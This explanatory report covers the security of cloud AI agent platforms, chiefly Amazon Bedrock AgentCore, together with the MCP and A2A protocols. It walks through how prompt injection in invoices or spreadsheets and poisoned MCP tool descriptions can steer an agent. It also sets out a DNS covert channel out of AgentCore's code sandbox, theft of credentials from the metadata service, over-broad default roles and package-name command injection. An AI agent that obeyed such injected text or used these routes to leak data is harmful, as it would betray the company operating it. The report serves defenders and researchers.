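# Security of cloud AI agent platforms and the supply chain of agent protocols and workflow tools

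## How hosted agents are built and what a security profile records

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as searching a mailbox, running a calculation or writing a record to a database. A hosted agent runs on a cloud provider's platform instead of the customer's own machines. The customer supplies instructions, a list of tools and usually some code, and the provider supplies the infrastructure to run the agent. Such platforms include Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

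Two of those three names are out of date. Google renamed Agent Engine "Agent Runtime" on April 22, 2026, when it folded Vertex AI into a larger product. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list all the changes, though an entry from June still uses the old name. Azure AI Foundry became Microsoft Foundry, according to Microsoft's guide to the change. Older advisories use the older names, so anyone searching for known flaws needs both the old and new names.

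Hosted agents are hard to secure because nobody can tell what they will do by reading the program beforehand. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, contrast agents with ordinary software, whose code a reviewer can inspect before release and trace path by path. An agent chooses its sequence of tools while it runs, partly based on the data it has just read, and people buy agents for that flexibility. A reviewer therefore does better to ask what the agent could reach if it went wrong. A security profile, as the term is used here, is a written answer to that question. It records a platform's identities, permissions, network access, stored data, dependencies and logs, and who is responsible for each.

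### The parts of a hosted agent

The language model itself only takes in text and returns text. When a model "uses a tool", it returns a structured request with the tool's name and some arguments. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model.

That software runs in the runtime, the environment that starts the agent, keeps it running and stops it. The software follows a loop in which it calls the model, executes whatever tool the model requested, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. AWS's *Overview* of AgentCore describes a ready-made version of this loop, in which every session runs in its own small virtual machine with a file system and a command shell.

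The code sandbox is an isolated environment for running programs that the agent writes during a task. This helps with long arithmetic, where a short script is more reliable than a language model. But an untrusted document may have influenced the script, so the platform has to treat it as hostile and keep it away from everything else.

An agent's short-term memory covers one conversation, while its long-term memory persists across sessions. AWS also lets several agents share a memory store, so a false entry from one agent can mislead the others.

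An agent also needs an identity, because cloud systems assign permissions to accounts. The execution role is the cloud identity under which an agent or its code runs, and it determines what they may read and change. Code commonly gets the role's temporary credentials from the metadata service, an internal address where code on a cloud machine can fetch its own settings. Google Cloud also has service agents, which are identities that Google creates and manages so that a service can reach a customer's resources. They are unrelated to AI agents.

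Tool connections link the agent to mailboxes, databases and business software. For example, AgentCore's Gateway turns a company's existing programming interfaces into tools that an agent can call. Logs, which vendors now sell as "observability", record the agent's model calls and tool calls.

### One invoice, from mailbox to ledger

In an invented example, a wholesaler gets a few hundred supplier invoices a week by email and has built an agent on one of these platforms to enter them in its books. The agent reaches the mailbox through a small open-source program that a developer downloaded, and the accounting system through a service that the accounting vendor runs.

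An email arrives with an invoice attached as a PDF and triggers a session. The runtime assembles the model's first prompt from the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and a note from memory that this supplier bills in euros and puts the tax on the last page. The model generates a request for the email. The runtime fetches it with the mailbox credential and adds the email and the text of the attachment to the model's context.

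The model then writes a short script to pull out the line items and check that they add up. The sandbox runs the script and returns the net amount, the tax and the total. Next the model requests a new ledger entry with the supplier, the amount and the due date. The runtime attaches a token for the accounting system, which checks the token and posts the entry. The agent saves a line to memory, and a trace of the whole run goes to the logs.

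Most of what can go wrong with this agent starts from one of two facts. The first is that the accounting system checked a token but could not check why the agent was making the entry, so it would also have accepted a wrong one. The second is that the model received the PDF's text and the company's instructions as a single stream of text, part of which came from someone outside the company.

### What the Model Context Protocol does

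Companies used to need a separate connector for each pairing of an AI assistant with a tool such as a calendar. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces these connectors with one shared format. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) dates the idea to the summer of 2024. Anthropic released the protocol as an open standard that November, and the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation, has hosted it since December 2025. By late November 2026, developers had downloaded the official software kits 5 billion times, with more than 4.5 billion of those downloads in the past year. The figure shows how fast MCP has spread, but it is a poor guide to how many companies depend on it, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly.

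An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent over the protocol. The AI application, which the documentation calls the host, opens a separate client connection to each server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, an exchange then goes roughly like this:

1. The client may ask the server which protocol versions and features it supports. This discovery step is optional for the client.
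2. The client requests the list of tools. For each tool the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments it expects.
3. The application merges the lists from all its servers into one catalog and makes it available to the model.
4. The model picks a tool, the client sends the call, and the result goes back into the model's context.

The current version of the specification is 2026-07-28. Its maintainers described the main change as a move to a stateless design (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The opening handshake and the session have been removed, and each request now carries its own version number and client details, so any copy of a server can answer it. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) schedules the next version for March 30, 2027.

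The trust problem arises in step 3, where the model chooses tools by reading descriptions written by the server's author. A dishonest author can hide instructions to the model in a description, which is known as tool poisoning. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the specification, requires clients to distrust a server's annotations, which are its own labels for how a tool behaves, unless they trust the server. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers have called this a compromise in which every annotation is a hint and each client decides how much weight to give it. But the rule applies to annotations, and the model still has to read a tool's description to choose it.

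The specification also recommends, but does not require, a person in the loop who can refuse a tool call. The invoice agent works at hours when no such person is at a screen, so nobody can refuse its calls unless the wholesaler builds an approval step, for example for entries above a certain amount. A tool list may also change over time, and servers send change notices only to clients that subscribed to them. The tools an agent has in June may therefore differ from those a security team reviewed in March. Here, "silent change" means that a server changes what it offers, or where it sends data, while its name and identifiers stay the same.

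People disagree about how much protection MCP itself should provide. Kale (2026), who has built agent systems on MCP for two years, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July version shifts enforcement from the protocol to developers and their endpoints. This argument has some merit because, without sessions, a server that keeps a transaction open between calls has to issue an identifier for it, and the developer should check on every call that the caller is entitled to use that identifier. But the same release tightened authorization by requiring clients to verify which login server issued a response and forbidding them to reuse credentials from one login server at another. Developers also carried most of the enforcement burden before 2026. Errico and colleagues had already objected that the June 2025 specification defined how programs communicate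 without enforcing authentication or access control.

Where a server runs strongly affects what it can do. A local server uses the STDIO transport, which means the application runs a command to start it as a process on the same machine and talks to it through standard input and output. The wholesaler's mailbox program works this way. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) points out that a local server's code runs with the user's credentials, network position and file system. A malicious local server can therefore read the user's files directly, without tricking the model.

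A remote server, like the accounting vendor's, runs on someone else's machines and receives requests over HTTP. It cannot browse the customer's disk, but it receives every argument the agent sends, and its operator can change it at any time without the customer installing anything. It also needs to verify who is calling. MCP recommends OAuth, the standard behind "log in with" buttons, but according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of November, the protocol's authorization is designed for a person with a browser, and existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens. An agent that posts invoices at dawn has nobody at a browser to log in, so its credentials are likely to be long-lived, which makes them useful to a thief for longer.

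### Agents that call agents, and workflow tools

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects one agent to another, often at a different company. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. In August 2026 the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation. Suppose the invoice agent needs to ask a credit bureau's agent whether a new supplier is genuine. It first fetches that agent's card, a file at a fixed web address with the agent's name, its skills and the address for requests. The card may be unsigned, because specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists digital signatures as optional. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is explicitly for agents that cooperate without access to each other's internals. The user therefore has to trust that the card is accurate, that the bureau has secured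 its own agent, and that the answer is based on evidence. The last of these is hard to check. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, reported in Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that A2A carries neither the identity of the person asking nor enough provenance for a second person to verify the answer, though they would still choose it again.

Workflow tools came before agents and now often contain them. In n8n, for example, a user draws a chain of steps on a canvas, such as extracting the attachment from an incoming email, sending it to a language model and writing the result to the accounting system. The wholesaler could have built its whole invoice process this way, with little code. To run that chain at night, the tool must log in to each system by itself, so it stores the passwords, keys and tokens for all of them. Encrypting these credentials helps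 protect them if someone steals the disk, but helps much less if someone takes over the running tool, which must be able to decrypt them to use them.

### Security terms

The software supply chain is all the outside code and services that end up in a program, together with the people and systems that deliver them. Customers cannot see most of it. The developer who installed the mailbox program chose one package, but that package needs others, which need others in turn. These additional packages are called transitive dependencies, and they run with the same rights as the one the developer chose.

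Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version or file hash, so that new releases are not installed automatically. A hash is stricter because it identifies the file's contents and not just its label. Pinning blocks fixes as well as poisoned updates, so somebody has to review new versions and update the pin. Customers can pin their client software but not the software on a remote server, which the operator controls.

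When someone finds a flaw in published software, it usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalog. One example is CVE-2025-6514, which Errico and colleagues list among the early MCP incidents. When mcp-remote, a package with more than 437,000 downloads, connected to a malicious server, the server could make it run an attacker's code. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw. CVSS rates severity from 0 to 10, and scores of 9 and above count as critical. The base score describes the flaw in general, so a 9.8 in a component that the wholesaler never exposes may matter less to it than a 6 in the program that reads its mail.

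Least privilege is the rule that an identity gets only the permissions its task needs. The invoice agent needs to read one mail folder and create ledger entries, but not to delete mail or change a supplier's bank details.

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. For the invoice agent, the obvious place for such text is an invoice, and the sender needs only the wholesaler's email address, not an account or technical access. Errico and colleagues doubt that agents can reliably tell such text from legitimate content. They borrow a test from the programmer Simon Willison, under which the text becomes dangerous when the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. The invoice agent's job requires the first two, and whether it meets the third depends on how the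 wholesaler configured it. Errico and colleagues also warn that an agent can do harm with no attacker present, by chaining permitted actions in a way that discloses something sensitive. A filter for malicious text won't catch that, but limits on what the agent can reach might prevent it.

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests to addresses the outsider chooses. Agents that fetch web addresses on request are unusually exposed to this old flaw. For example, if the invoice agent has a tool that downloads invoices from links in emails, and the tool accepts any address, a sender can include a link to a resource inside the cloud environment that they couldn't reach directly. The most valuable target is the metadata service, since it may return credentials.

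### The seven fields of a profile

A profile has seven fields. The right-hand column gives the sort of question that each one raises for the invoice agent.

| Field | What it records | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The accounts under which the agent, its code and its tools act | Does it have its own role, or share one with other agents? |
| Permissions | What each of those accounts may read and change | Can it alter bank details as well as post entries? |
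| Network egress | Where traffic can go when it leaves the environment, including domain name (DNS) lookups | Can the sandbox reach the open internet? |
| Stored data | What the platform keeps, where, and for how long | Where do invoice texts and supplier notes end up? |
| Dependencies | Packages, base images and MCP servers, with their versions | Who wrote the mailbox program, and what does it install? |
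| Logging | Which actions leave a record, and who can read it | Can an auditor match a ledger entry to the email behind it? |
| Who patches | The party that must fix each component | Who updates the PDF library? |

Identity and permissions are separate fields because a company can get one right and the other wrong. Companies in a hurry often give an agent its own account but far too many rights. A different mistake is to run five agents on one shared account, which gives each agent the rights that any of the five needs and makes it impossible to tell from the logs which one acted. Platforms now offer alternatives to shared accounts. Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service can give each agent a dedicated identity, and Google's Agent Identity, generally available since April 2026, lets an agent authenticate either as itself or on behalf of a user. A company may not use these features, so a profile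 should record what it actually configured.

Some platforms add another layer of permission control. AgentCore's Policy service applies fixed rules to tool calls at the gateway before they run. Google has a preview feature that compares a proposed call with the user's intent and with business rules written in plain English. Fixed rules are cruder, but persuasive text in an invoice cannot override them. Neither approach replaces network limits, because sandboxed code can open its own connection without making a tool call.

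DNS belongs under egress because a lookup sends a message outside the platform. The name a program looks up can carry data to whoever runs the server for that domain, even if the platform blocks every ordinary connection. The egress field should also distinguish between product categories. For example, Microsoft offers private networking for agents that customers define through prompts or workflows, but what it calls hosted agents, which run the customer's own code, don't have it while they are in preview.

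Logging and stored data overlap more than the table shows. Since June 2026, Google has turned on tracing by default for new agents that customers build with its development kit. Customers can separately choose to record the full text of prompts and responses, which Google recommends keeping in a storage bucket. A wholesaler that does this gets a much better audit trail, but also a second archive of its suppliers' invoices that needs access rules. Google's Memory Bank also keeps an unalterable history of earlier versions of each memory, which is useful evidence if an injected instruction once entered memory.

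### Who is responsible for what

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers, an arrangement called shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, the machines, the host operating systems and the isolation between customers. The customer secures its own code, its data and the permissions it grants. On an agent platform the provider's share is larger, because it also runs the agent loop, the sandbox and often the memory. Microsoft's summary for its hosted agents is "You bring your code; Foundry Agent Service handles the rest", and it explicitly includes security in the rest. That is a fair description of server maintenance, but it can't be true of permissions, because Microsoft has no way of knowing that an invoice agent shouldn't change bank details.

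The boundary also depends on how the agent is deployed. Microsoft lets customers package an agent as a container, in which case they control the system libraries and must update them. Customers can instead upload only their code, and the platform installs the dependencies when it sets up the agent. The customer still writes the list of dependencies, and if it names packages without versions, each new deployment may install releases that nobody at the customer's company has reviewed.

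Responsibility for default settings is hard to divide between provider and customer. The provider sets the default role and network mode and writes the sample code that customers copy, but the customer is formally responsible for whatever it leaves in place. When a default is too permissive, each side can blame the other with some justification.

More than two parties are responsible for fixing parts of the wholesaler's agent. The cloud provider fixes the sandbox, the accounting vendor fixes its remote server, and the mailbox program depends on its maintainer, possibly a single volunteer. A fix to the mailbox program does not protect the wholesaler until one of its developers updates the pinned version.

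## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: an isolation promise and broad default roles

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents in production. AWS opened a preview in July 2025 and launched the full service that October. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, counts seven parts. Runtime hosts the agent, Memory stores what it learns, Gateway connects it to tools, Identity handles its logins, and Observability records what it does. Browser and Code Interpreter are tools the agent can use. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* list many later additions, including a catalog of a company's agents and a way for agents to pay for services.

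During the platform's first year, security researchers found weaknesses in what code could reach from inside the virtual machine that AWS starts for each session. The Code Interpreter's sandbox let data out although AWS had promised complete isolation, and the permissions that AWS's setup tool gave to new agents let one agent reach into others. Nobody broke out of the virtual machine itself, and BeyondTrust (2026), a company that sells access-management software, praised that part of the design as stronger than what other agent platforms offer.

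### The three network modes

The Code Interpreter is AgentCore's code sandbox, where the wholesaler's agent would run its script for adding up line items. AWS supplies a built-in interpreter, which came without any AWS credentials when Sonrai Security, a cloud security company, tested it for Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore*. Customers can also create custom interpreters. For these they may attach an execution role, and they must choose one of three network modes:

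- Public mode gives the code access to the whole internet.
- Sandbox mode blocks the internet but keeps a route to Amazon S3, AWS's file storage.
- VPC mode connects the interpreter to the customer's virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network inside AWS whose routes and firewalls the customer controls.

Sandbox mode looks like the natural choice for the invoice script, which needs a file from S3 and nothing from the internet. It also takes almost no effort to set up, while VPC mode requires the customer to supply subnets, firewall rules and private connections to each AWS service the code needs, as AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* explains.

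AWS originally described Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". This was never quite true, because code in the sandbox could reach S3, AWS's own storage service, over the network through the same interface that any other program uses. According to BeyondTrust, customers had insisted on S3 access. A program has to look up S3's address by name before connecting, and AWS had left lookups open for every name on the internet.

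### How a name lookup carries data out

Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the opening after noticing an address for uploading log files to S3 in the virtual machine's settings. They reasoned that the machine must be able to look up domain names to send files there, so they tried an AWS name and then google.com. Both resolved, though the sandbox blocked any connection to Google.

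A lookup in DNS, the internet's directory of names, is enough to leak data. The sandbox sends its query to a resolver that AWS runs. If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it forwards the query to the name server responsible for that domain. Anyone who registers a domain can run its name server and read every query that arrives. A program can therefore put a piece of data in front of the domain, as if it were the name of a machine there, and look up the result. AWS's resolver then delivers the data to the domain's owner. The owner also chooses the answer, which can carry instructions back to the program.

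Unit 42 confirmed this using a test word and its own domain. BeyondTrust built a two-way channel and used it to send commands to the sandbox and read the output. With the permissions of the interpreter's execution role, its researchers listed storage buckets and copied out whole files of invented customer records and access keys. Each DNS lookup holds only a short piece of text, so large files are slow to copy. But an access key is short, and a thief who has one may not need to send the files over DNS.

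To use any of this, an attacker must first get code to run in the sandbox. BeyondTrust names prompt injection as one method, and its demonstration used a spreadsheet file with hidden instructions that a model might follow when it writes its analysis script. An invoice could do the same to the wholesaler's agent. A poisoned package is another method, since the interpreter comes with more than 270 third-party packages. BeyondTrust's evidence for the channel is much stronger than its evidence that an attacker can get code to run. It gives no figure for how often a model obeys such a file, and it recommends newer models partly because they resist blatant injections better. But a sandbox is meant to contain harmful code once it is running, so AWS could not reasonably have relied on the model to keep such code out.

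### From the first report to the fix

BeyondTrust reported the DNS channel to AWS on September 1, 2025, and AWS reproduced it within three days. Sonrai Security published the first findings, which concerned credentials. VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* dates them to September 2025.

Sonrai Security had already shown that anyone with permission to invoke a custom interpreter can in effect use its execution role, because the interpreter runs whatever code the caller sends. For example, a developer with few permissions of her own could act with those of the finance team's interpreter. Sonrai's *Sandboxed to Compromised* extended this finding to Sandbox mode, where code could read the role's temporary credentials from the metadata service and return them to the caller as ordinary output. Sonrai then used the credentials on an outside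 machine to call an AWS service that the sandbox blocked. An AWS filter rejected code containing certain strings, but Sonrai evaded it easily.

AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behavior and that customers were responsible for the role's permissions. It also published *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which warns that any code inside the virtual machine can read the credentials, whatever the network mode. In the same guidance, AWS says an interpreter's role should have no more rights than the people who may invoke it, which is a useful rule for the case of the junior developer.

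AWS changed its plans for fixing the DNS channel more than once. It asked BeyondTrust for a full demonstration with two-way communication, received one in October, and put a fix into production on November 1. On November 17 it told BeyondTrust that it had rolled the fix back "due to other factors" and was working on a more robust one. Unit 42 reported the same channel to AWS that day. On December 23 AWS told BeyondTrust that it would change the documentation instead of fixing the issue. A week later it gave the researcher a $100 gift card and rated the issue 7.5 (high severity) on the CVSS scale.

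The new wording describes Sandbox mode as having "limited external network access". AWS said publicly that the service was working as expected, that S3 operations needed DNS, and that customers wanting complete isolation should use VPC mode. According to Gebala, nobody assigned the behavior a CVE number because AWS classed it as documented. A company that tracks its exposure through CVE feeds would therefore have missed it.

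Unit 42's report of November 17 also described a separate problem, which AWS treated as one to fix. The metadata service in AgentCore's virtual machines has two versions. Under version 1, a program sends a simple request and gets the credentials. Under version 2, it must first send a different kind of request to obtain a session token, then attach the token to every later request. In server-side request forgery, an attacker typically controls the address a server contacts but not the type of request or its headers, which is enough to get credentials from version 1 but usually not from version 2. Trend Micro, which sells cloud security checks, recommends that customers require version 2 for this reason.

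AgentCore's Runtime accepted version 1. If an agent had a tool that downloaded files from links without checking them, like the one imagined earlier for the invoice agent, an attacker could have used it to steal the credentials of the agent's role, without prompt injection or running code in a sandbox. Amazon's older virtual servers had the same weakness years ago, and version 2 of their metadata service fixed it, so Unit 42 was right to call this a regression.

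On February 14, 2026, AWS made version 2 the only version for newly deployed agents. Agents deployed before that date can still accept version 1 until their owner turns it off with the requireMMDSV2 setting, documented in AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration*. Browser and Code Interpreter accept both versions by default, except in accounts that first used AgentCore after the change. Accepting version 1 is a smaller concern there, because code inside an interpreter can also perform the extra step that version 2 requires.

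BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026, and Unit 42 followed on April 7. According to an update to BeyondTrust's article dated April 22, AWS closed the DNS channel in Sandbox mode after all on April 15. Gebala places the fix before April 7, but he ran his own tests only on April 26, so BeyondTrust's date is better supported.

The closure undermines AWS's earlier argument. S3 does need name lookups, but only for AWS's own names, and after April the sandbox resolved those while refusing others. AWS fairly noted that VPC mode existed for stricter needs, but that point is weaker for customers who chose Sandbox mode while the documentation still promised complete isolation. Unit 42 observes that people often give a sandboxed interpreter powerful roles that they would never give a public one. Rewording the documentation does not change roles that customers attached months earlier.

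AWS's lasting fix came seven and a half months after BeyondTrust's report but only one month after publication. BeyondTrust says the fix followed the disclosure, and publicity is a plausible explanation, but AWS has not given its reasons.

Published sources now conflict on whether data can leak through DNS in Sandbox mode. Press reports from March, such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, describe the channel as open by design, which was correct at the time. BeyondTrust's article has a note that DNS leaks are no longer possible in Sandbox mode, but the March text below it still says they are. AWS's release notes for February and April 2026 mention neither the metadata change nor the DNS fix. AWS's *Resource management* now says that Sandbox mode provides limited external access to AWS services, such as S3. It no longer includes the remark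 about DNS resolution that Unit 42 had quoted from AWS's developer guide, which is consistent with the channel being closed.

### Gebala's retest of April 26, 2026

Gebala, a cloud engineer who maintains an open-source AWS scanner, tested whether the recommended settings worked. He created one interpreter in each mode, ran the same script in all of them, and recorded which names resolved and which connections opened. For VPC mode, he built a private network with no route to the internet. He then repeated the VPC test after adding Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, an AWS service that filters lookups, with a rule that allowed only names under amazonaws.com.

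| Mode | Lookups of outside names | Direct connections |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Worked | Anywhere |
| Sandbox | Failed | S3 only |
| VPC without DNS firewall | Worked | Only the AWS service with a private connection |
| VPC with DNS firewall | Failed | Only the AWS service with a private connection |

The surprising row is VPC mode without a DNS firewall, where google.com still resolved in Gebala's private network even though a connection to it timed out. AWS had recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted "complete network isolation". But the standard resolver that AWS provides in every VPC looks up any public name, whether or not the network has a route to the internet. After the April fix, a customer who had followed the advice to move from Sandbox to VPC mode but had not added a DNS firewall had weaker protection against DNS leaks than one who had stayed in Sandbox mode.

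AWS's public statement listed control over DNS among the benefits of VPC mode, and the company told Unit 42 that the DNS firewall could block this kind of leak. But customers have to switch on DNS filtering themselves, and AWS's instructions for VPC mode list only narrow firewall rules and flow logs as security best practices.

Gebala tested only his own account, in one region, Frankfurt. He never set up a name server to receive data, so he showed that outside names resolve but not that data arrives. A resolver may also answer a query for a name as common as google.com from a stored copy, without contacting another server. These limits offer little reassurance, because Unit 42 and BeyondTrust had already received data through a resolver in Sandbox mode, and DNS works the same way in a VPC. The before-and-after comparison is also persuasive, since only the firewall changed between the two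 runs. A company that depends on the result should still repeat the test in its own account and region, using a domain it controls. The experiment took Gebala six hours and cost eight cents.

He also suggests that Unit 42 may have tested Public mode under an older label, but this is very unlikely. BeyondTrust independently found the same behavior in Sandbox mode, AWS reproduced it, and AWS publicly confirmed that Sandbox mode had DNS enabled.

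Automated checks can miss the problem. AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, a compliance rule that customers can switch on, marks interpreters in Public and Sandbox mode as non-compliant. It checks only the mode, so an interpreter in VPC mode passes with or without a DNS firewall. Gebala's audit script has the same gap and labels every VPC interpreter "OK". It also omits AWS's built-in interpreter, which doesn't appear in the list the script requests.

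Code in Sandbox mode can still read the execution role's credentials and reach S3. If the role can write to storage outside the company, injected code could save a stolen file in an attacker's bucket. Gebala describes this route but did not test it. No network setting in Sandbox mode blocks it, so companies have to restrict the execution role to specific buckets.

### Credentials inside the virtual machine

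Version 2 of the metadata service protects against outsiders who can only make a server send a request. It was not designed to stop code already running inside the machine. In a second article, from mid-2026, BeyondTrust shows that such code could still read the role's credentials in all four places where AgentCore runs customer workloads: Runtime, Code Interpreter, Browser and Harness, AWS's ready-made agent loop.

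The article focuses mainly on the risk from a permission called InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand. AWS introduced the feature it controls in March 2026 so that customers could run tests or builds directly in an agent's session. Anyone with the permission can run commands with full administrator rights in the agent's virtual machine. These commands bypass the agent, the model and any guardrails, so carefully written agent instructions can't stop them. AWS's ready-made full-access policy includes the permission, as does any policy that grants all AgentCore actions. AWS advises against giving it to anyone who doesn't need to run commands directly. This is documented behavior and AWS has not announced a fix, so customers have to restrict the permission themselves.

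Customers can run Code Interpreter and Browser without an execution role, which leaves no credentials on the machine to steal. The wholesaler's arithmetic script, for example, doesn't need a role if the agent passes it the invoice text directly. When an agent does need AWS resources, Sonrai recommends putting each routine operation into a small fixed function that the agent calls through Gateway. An injected instruction could still make the agent misuse a function, for instance by posting a wrong amount, but could not add a new operation.

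Theft of this kind is also hard to detect afterwards. By default, CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records when somebody creates an interpreter but not when somebody uses one. To record use, customers have to turn on "data events" and pay to store them. Even then, the log shows who made the call and when, but not the code. AWS keeps the text of commands sent to a Runtime agent by default, but customers must set up log delivery separately for Code Interpreter. Sonrai points out that if a thief uses the stolen credentials elsewhere, CloudTrail attributes the actions to the interpreter. A few extra file reads are unlikely to stand out if the interpreter already reads files all day.

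### The starter toolkit's automatic role

Network limits and credential theft matter so much because a typical role grants broad permissions. Many early AgentCore users got their agent's role from the starter toolkit, a command-line tool that AWS offered for deploying agents quickly. If a developer didn't name an existing role, the toolkit created one. Unit 42 examined this role in the second part of its research and called what it found "Agent God Mode".

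The role's policy used wildcards, which are asterisks in the place where a policy would otherwise name a particular resource. An asterisk covers every resource of that kind in the account. Unit 42 found four permissions of this sort:

- The agent could read and alter the memory of every other agent.
- It could run code in every code interpreter. Each interpreter acts under its own role, so the agent could borrow the rights of the most powerful one.
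- It could download every container image in the account's registry, including images of software that had nothing to do with agents.
- It could start every other agent.

Suppose the wholesaler's personnel department also has an agent, deployed from the same account but unrelated to the invoice agent. To read the personnel agent's memory, an attacker who controls the invoice agent would need the memory's identifier, which is hard to guess. But the invoice agent's role is allowed to download the personnel agent's image, and Unit 42 found such an identifier in a configuration file inside an image. The permissions to download images and read memory may each look tolerable, but together they could expose confidential conversations. An attacker could also add false entries to the memory, which the personnel agent would later read as its own notes.

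The attacker first has to control the invoice agent's credentials or code. A misleading invoice is not enough if the model has only a few fixed tools, none of which downloads images. The role becomes dangerous when combined with other weaknesses, such as version 1 of the metadata service, which could have exposed the role's credentials to an outsider.

Accounts of the role differ in detail. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* reports the same wildcard permissions as Unit 42, over memory, interpreters, agents and images. BeyondTrust also lists read access to all S3 storage, full access to AWS's DynamoDB databases, and access to every password in Secrets Manager. The sample policy in the toolkit's documentation, AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, is narrower than any of these. It covers images in every repository but gives no rights over memory, interpreters or S3. The accounts may differ because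 they describe different versions of the toolkit. A company can find out what its own agent may do only by reading the role in its account.

AWS did not dispute the finding. Its security team told Unit 42 that the automatic roles have a flat structure that violates least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". AWS added a warning to the documentation that the roles are for development and testing. This is a reasonable position for a tool meant for quick demonstrations, but prototypes often become products, and developers who read the setup instructions once have no reason to revisit a role that works. Unit 42 has no figure for how many production agents run under such roles, so the size of the problem is unknown. Google's default agent identity also had far more access than a single agent needs.

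AWS no longer recommends the starter toolkit for new projects. Its replacement, the AgentCore CLI, became generally available in March 2026 and reached version 1.0 in October. The new tool also creates policies that grant broad access for rapid prototyping. In documentation from mid-2026, AWS gave nearly the same warning as before, that these policies are unsuitable for production. AWS now tells customers to prepare a production environment in advance with custom policies.

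Moving an old project to the new tool doesn't fix its role either. On March 30, 2026, AWS accepted *feat(import): extract and pass through executionRoleArn from starter toolkit YAML* (jesseturner21, 2026), a code change that lets an imported project keep its existing execution role. Without it, the import would have created a new role, which might have broken working agents. But an agent from 2025 can now arrive in the new tool with all its old wildcards, and a team may assume that the migration removed them.

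### Two flaws in one package installer

AWS also publishes a Python software development kit (SDK) that developers use in their applications to control AgentCore. Its install_packages() function installs extra Python packages in the Code Interpreter. It builds the installation command from package names that the application supplies. If the function doesn't check those names properly, someone can supply a "name" that is really an extra instruction to the installer.

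AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), a bulletin of June 17, describes a flaw in a function that checked package names against an incomplete list of forbidden patterns. A crafted name could make the installer fetch packages from a server chosen by an outsider, or expose files from the sandbox. The flaw affected versions from 1.1.3 until 1.6.1 fixed it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2395* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, rates its severity at 7.3 under CVSS version 3 and 8.4 under version 4.

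Five weeks later AWS published a second bulletin about the same function. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), a crafted package name might let a logged-in user run any command in the sandbox. The flaw affects all versions before 1.18.1, including those with the June fix. The severity score is again 8.4 in OSV's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026).

The severity of this flaw depends on who supplies the package name, since the sandbox is already built for running commands. Suppose the wholesaler's application lets the model request a package when an invoice arrives in an unusual file format. The developers may have meant to let the model, and indirectly the sender of the invoice, choose only a package. The flaw might let the sender run commands under the interpreter's role, and everything in the preceding sections about credentials would then apply.

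The second fix suggests that the first blocked known bad inputs but left the underlying method weak. AWS has not explained how the two flaws are connected, so this is an inference, but its advice supports it. In June, AWS told customers who couldn't upgrade to use a fixed list of approved packages and to keep outside text away from the function. In July, it told them to keep model-generated text away too, and to check names against the strict naming rules of Python's public package index, including the optional part of a name that requests extra features. Defining valid names is safer than listing forbidden patterns, because any trick missing from the list can get through.

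Gebala used version 1.6.4 of the kit in his April tests, so the first fix was available at least seven weeks before AWS announced the flaw. During that time, customers who updated routinely received the fix, but those who had pinned an older version had no bulletin telling them to update. Anyone who then pinned 1.6.1 in June, as the bulletin allowed, was exposed to the second flaw and had to update again in July. Version 1.18.1 and later fix both flaws. AWS can't install the update for its customers because the kit is part of their applications. AWS also reminds anyone who has copied the code into another project to patch the copy.

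### Controls that AWS has added since

Sonrai's main complaint in 2025 was that AgentCore had no resource policies. A resource policy is attached to a single resource, such as one interpreter, and controls who may use it. Without them, a company had to either check every identity in its account to be sure none could reach a sensitive interpreter, or set an organization-wide rule that ordinary developers can't edit.

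AWS has filled much of this gap. It introduced resource policies for Memory in March 2026, and its June release notes describe one for Runtime that makes an agent accept calls only from the company's gateway. In November it added organization-wide limits on who may use AgentCore resources, which also apply to requests from outside the organization. Since January 2026, companies have been able to require that new agents and interpreters connect to approved private networks. Since October, they have also been able to confine each session to its own data when several sessions share a role, but only on the newer version of Runtime. This would suit an agent that serves many customers, where no customer's session should have access to another's files.

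All of these controls are optional. A company that deployed an agent in 2025 and hasn't changed it since has the Sandbox DNS fix, which AWS applied itself, but doesn't automatically have version 2 of the metadata service, a narrower role, a DNS firewall or a safe version of the software kit.

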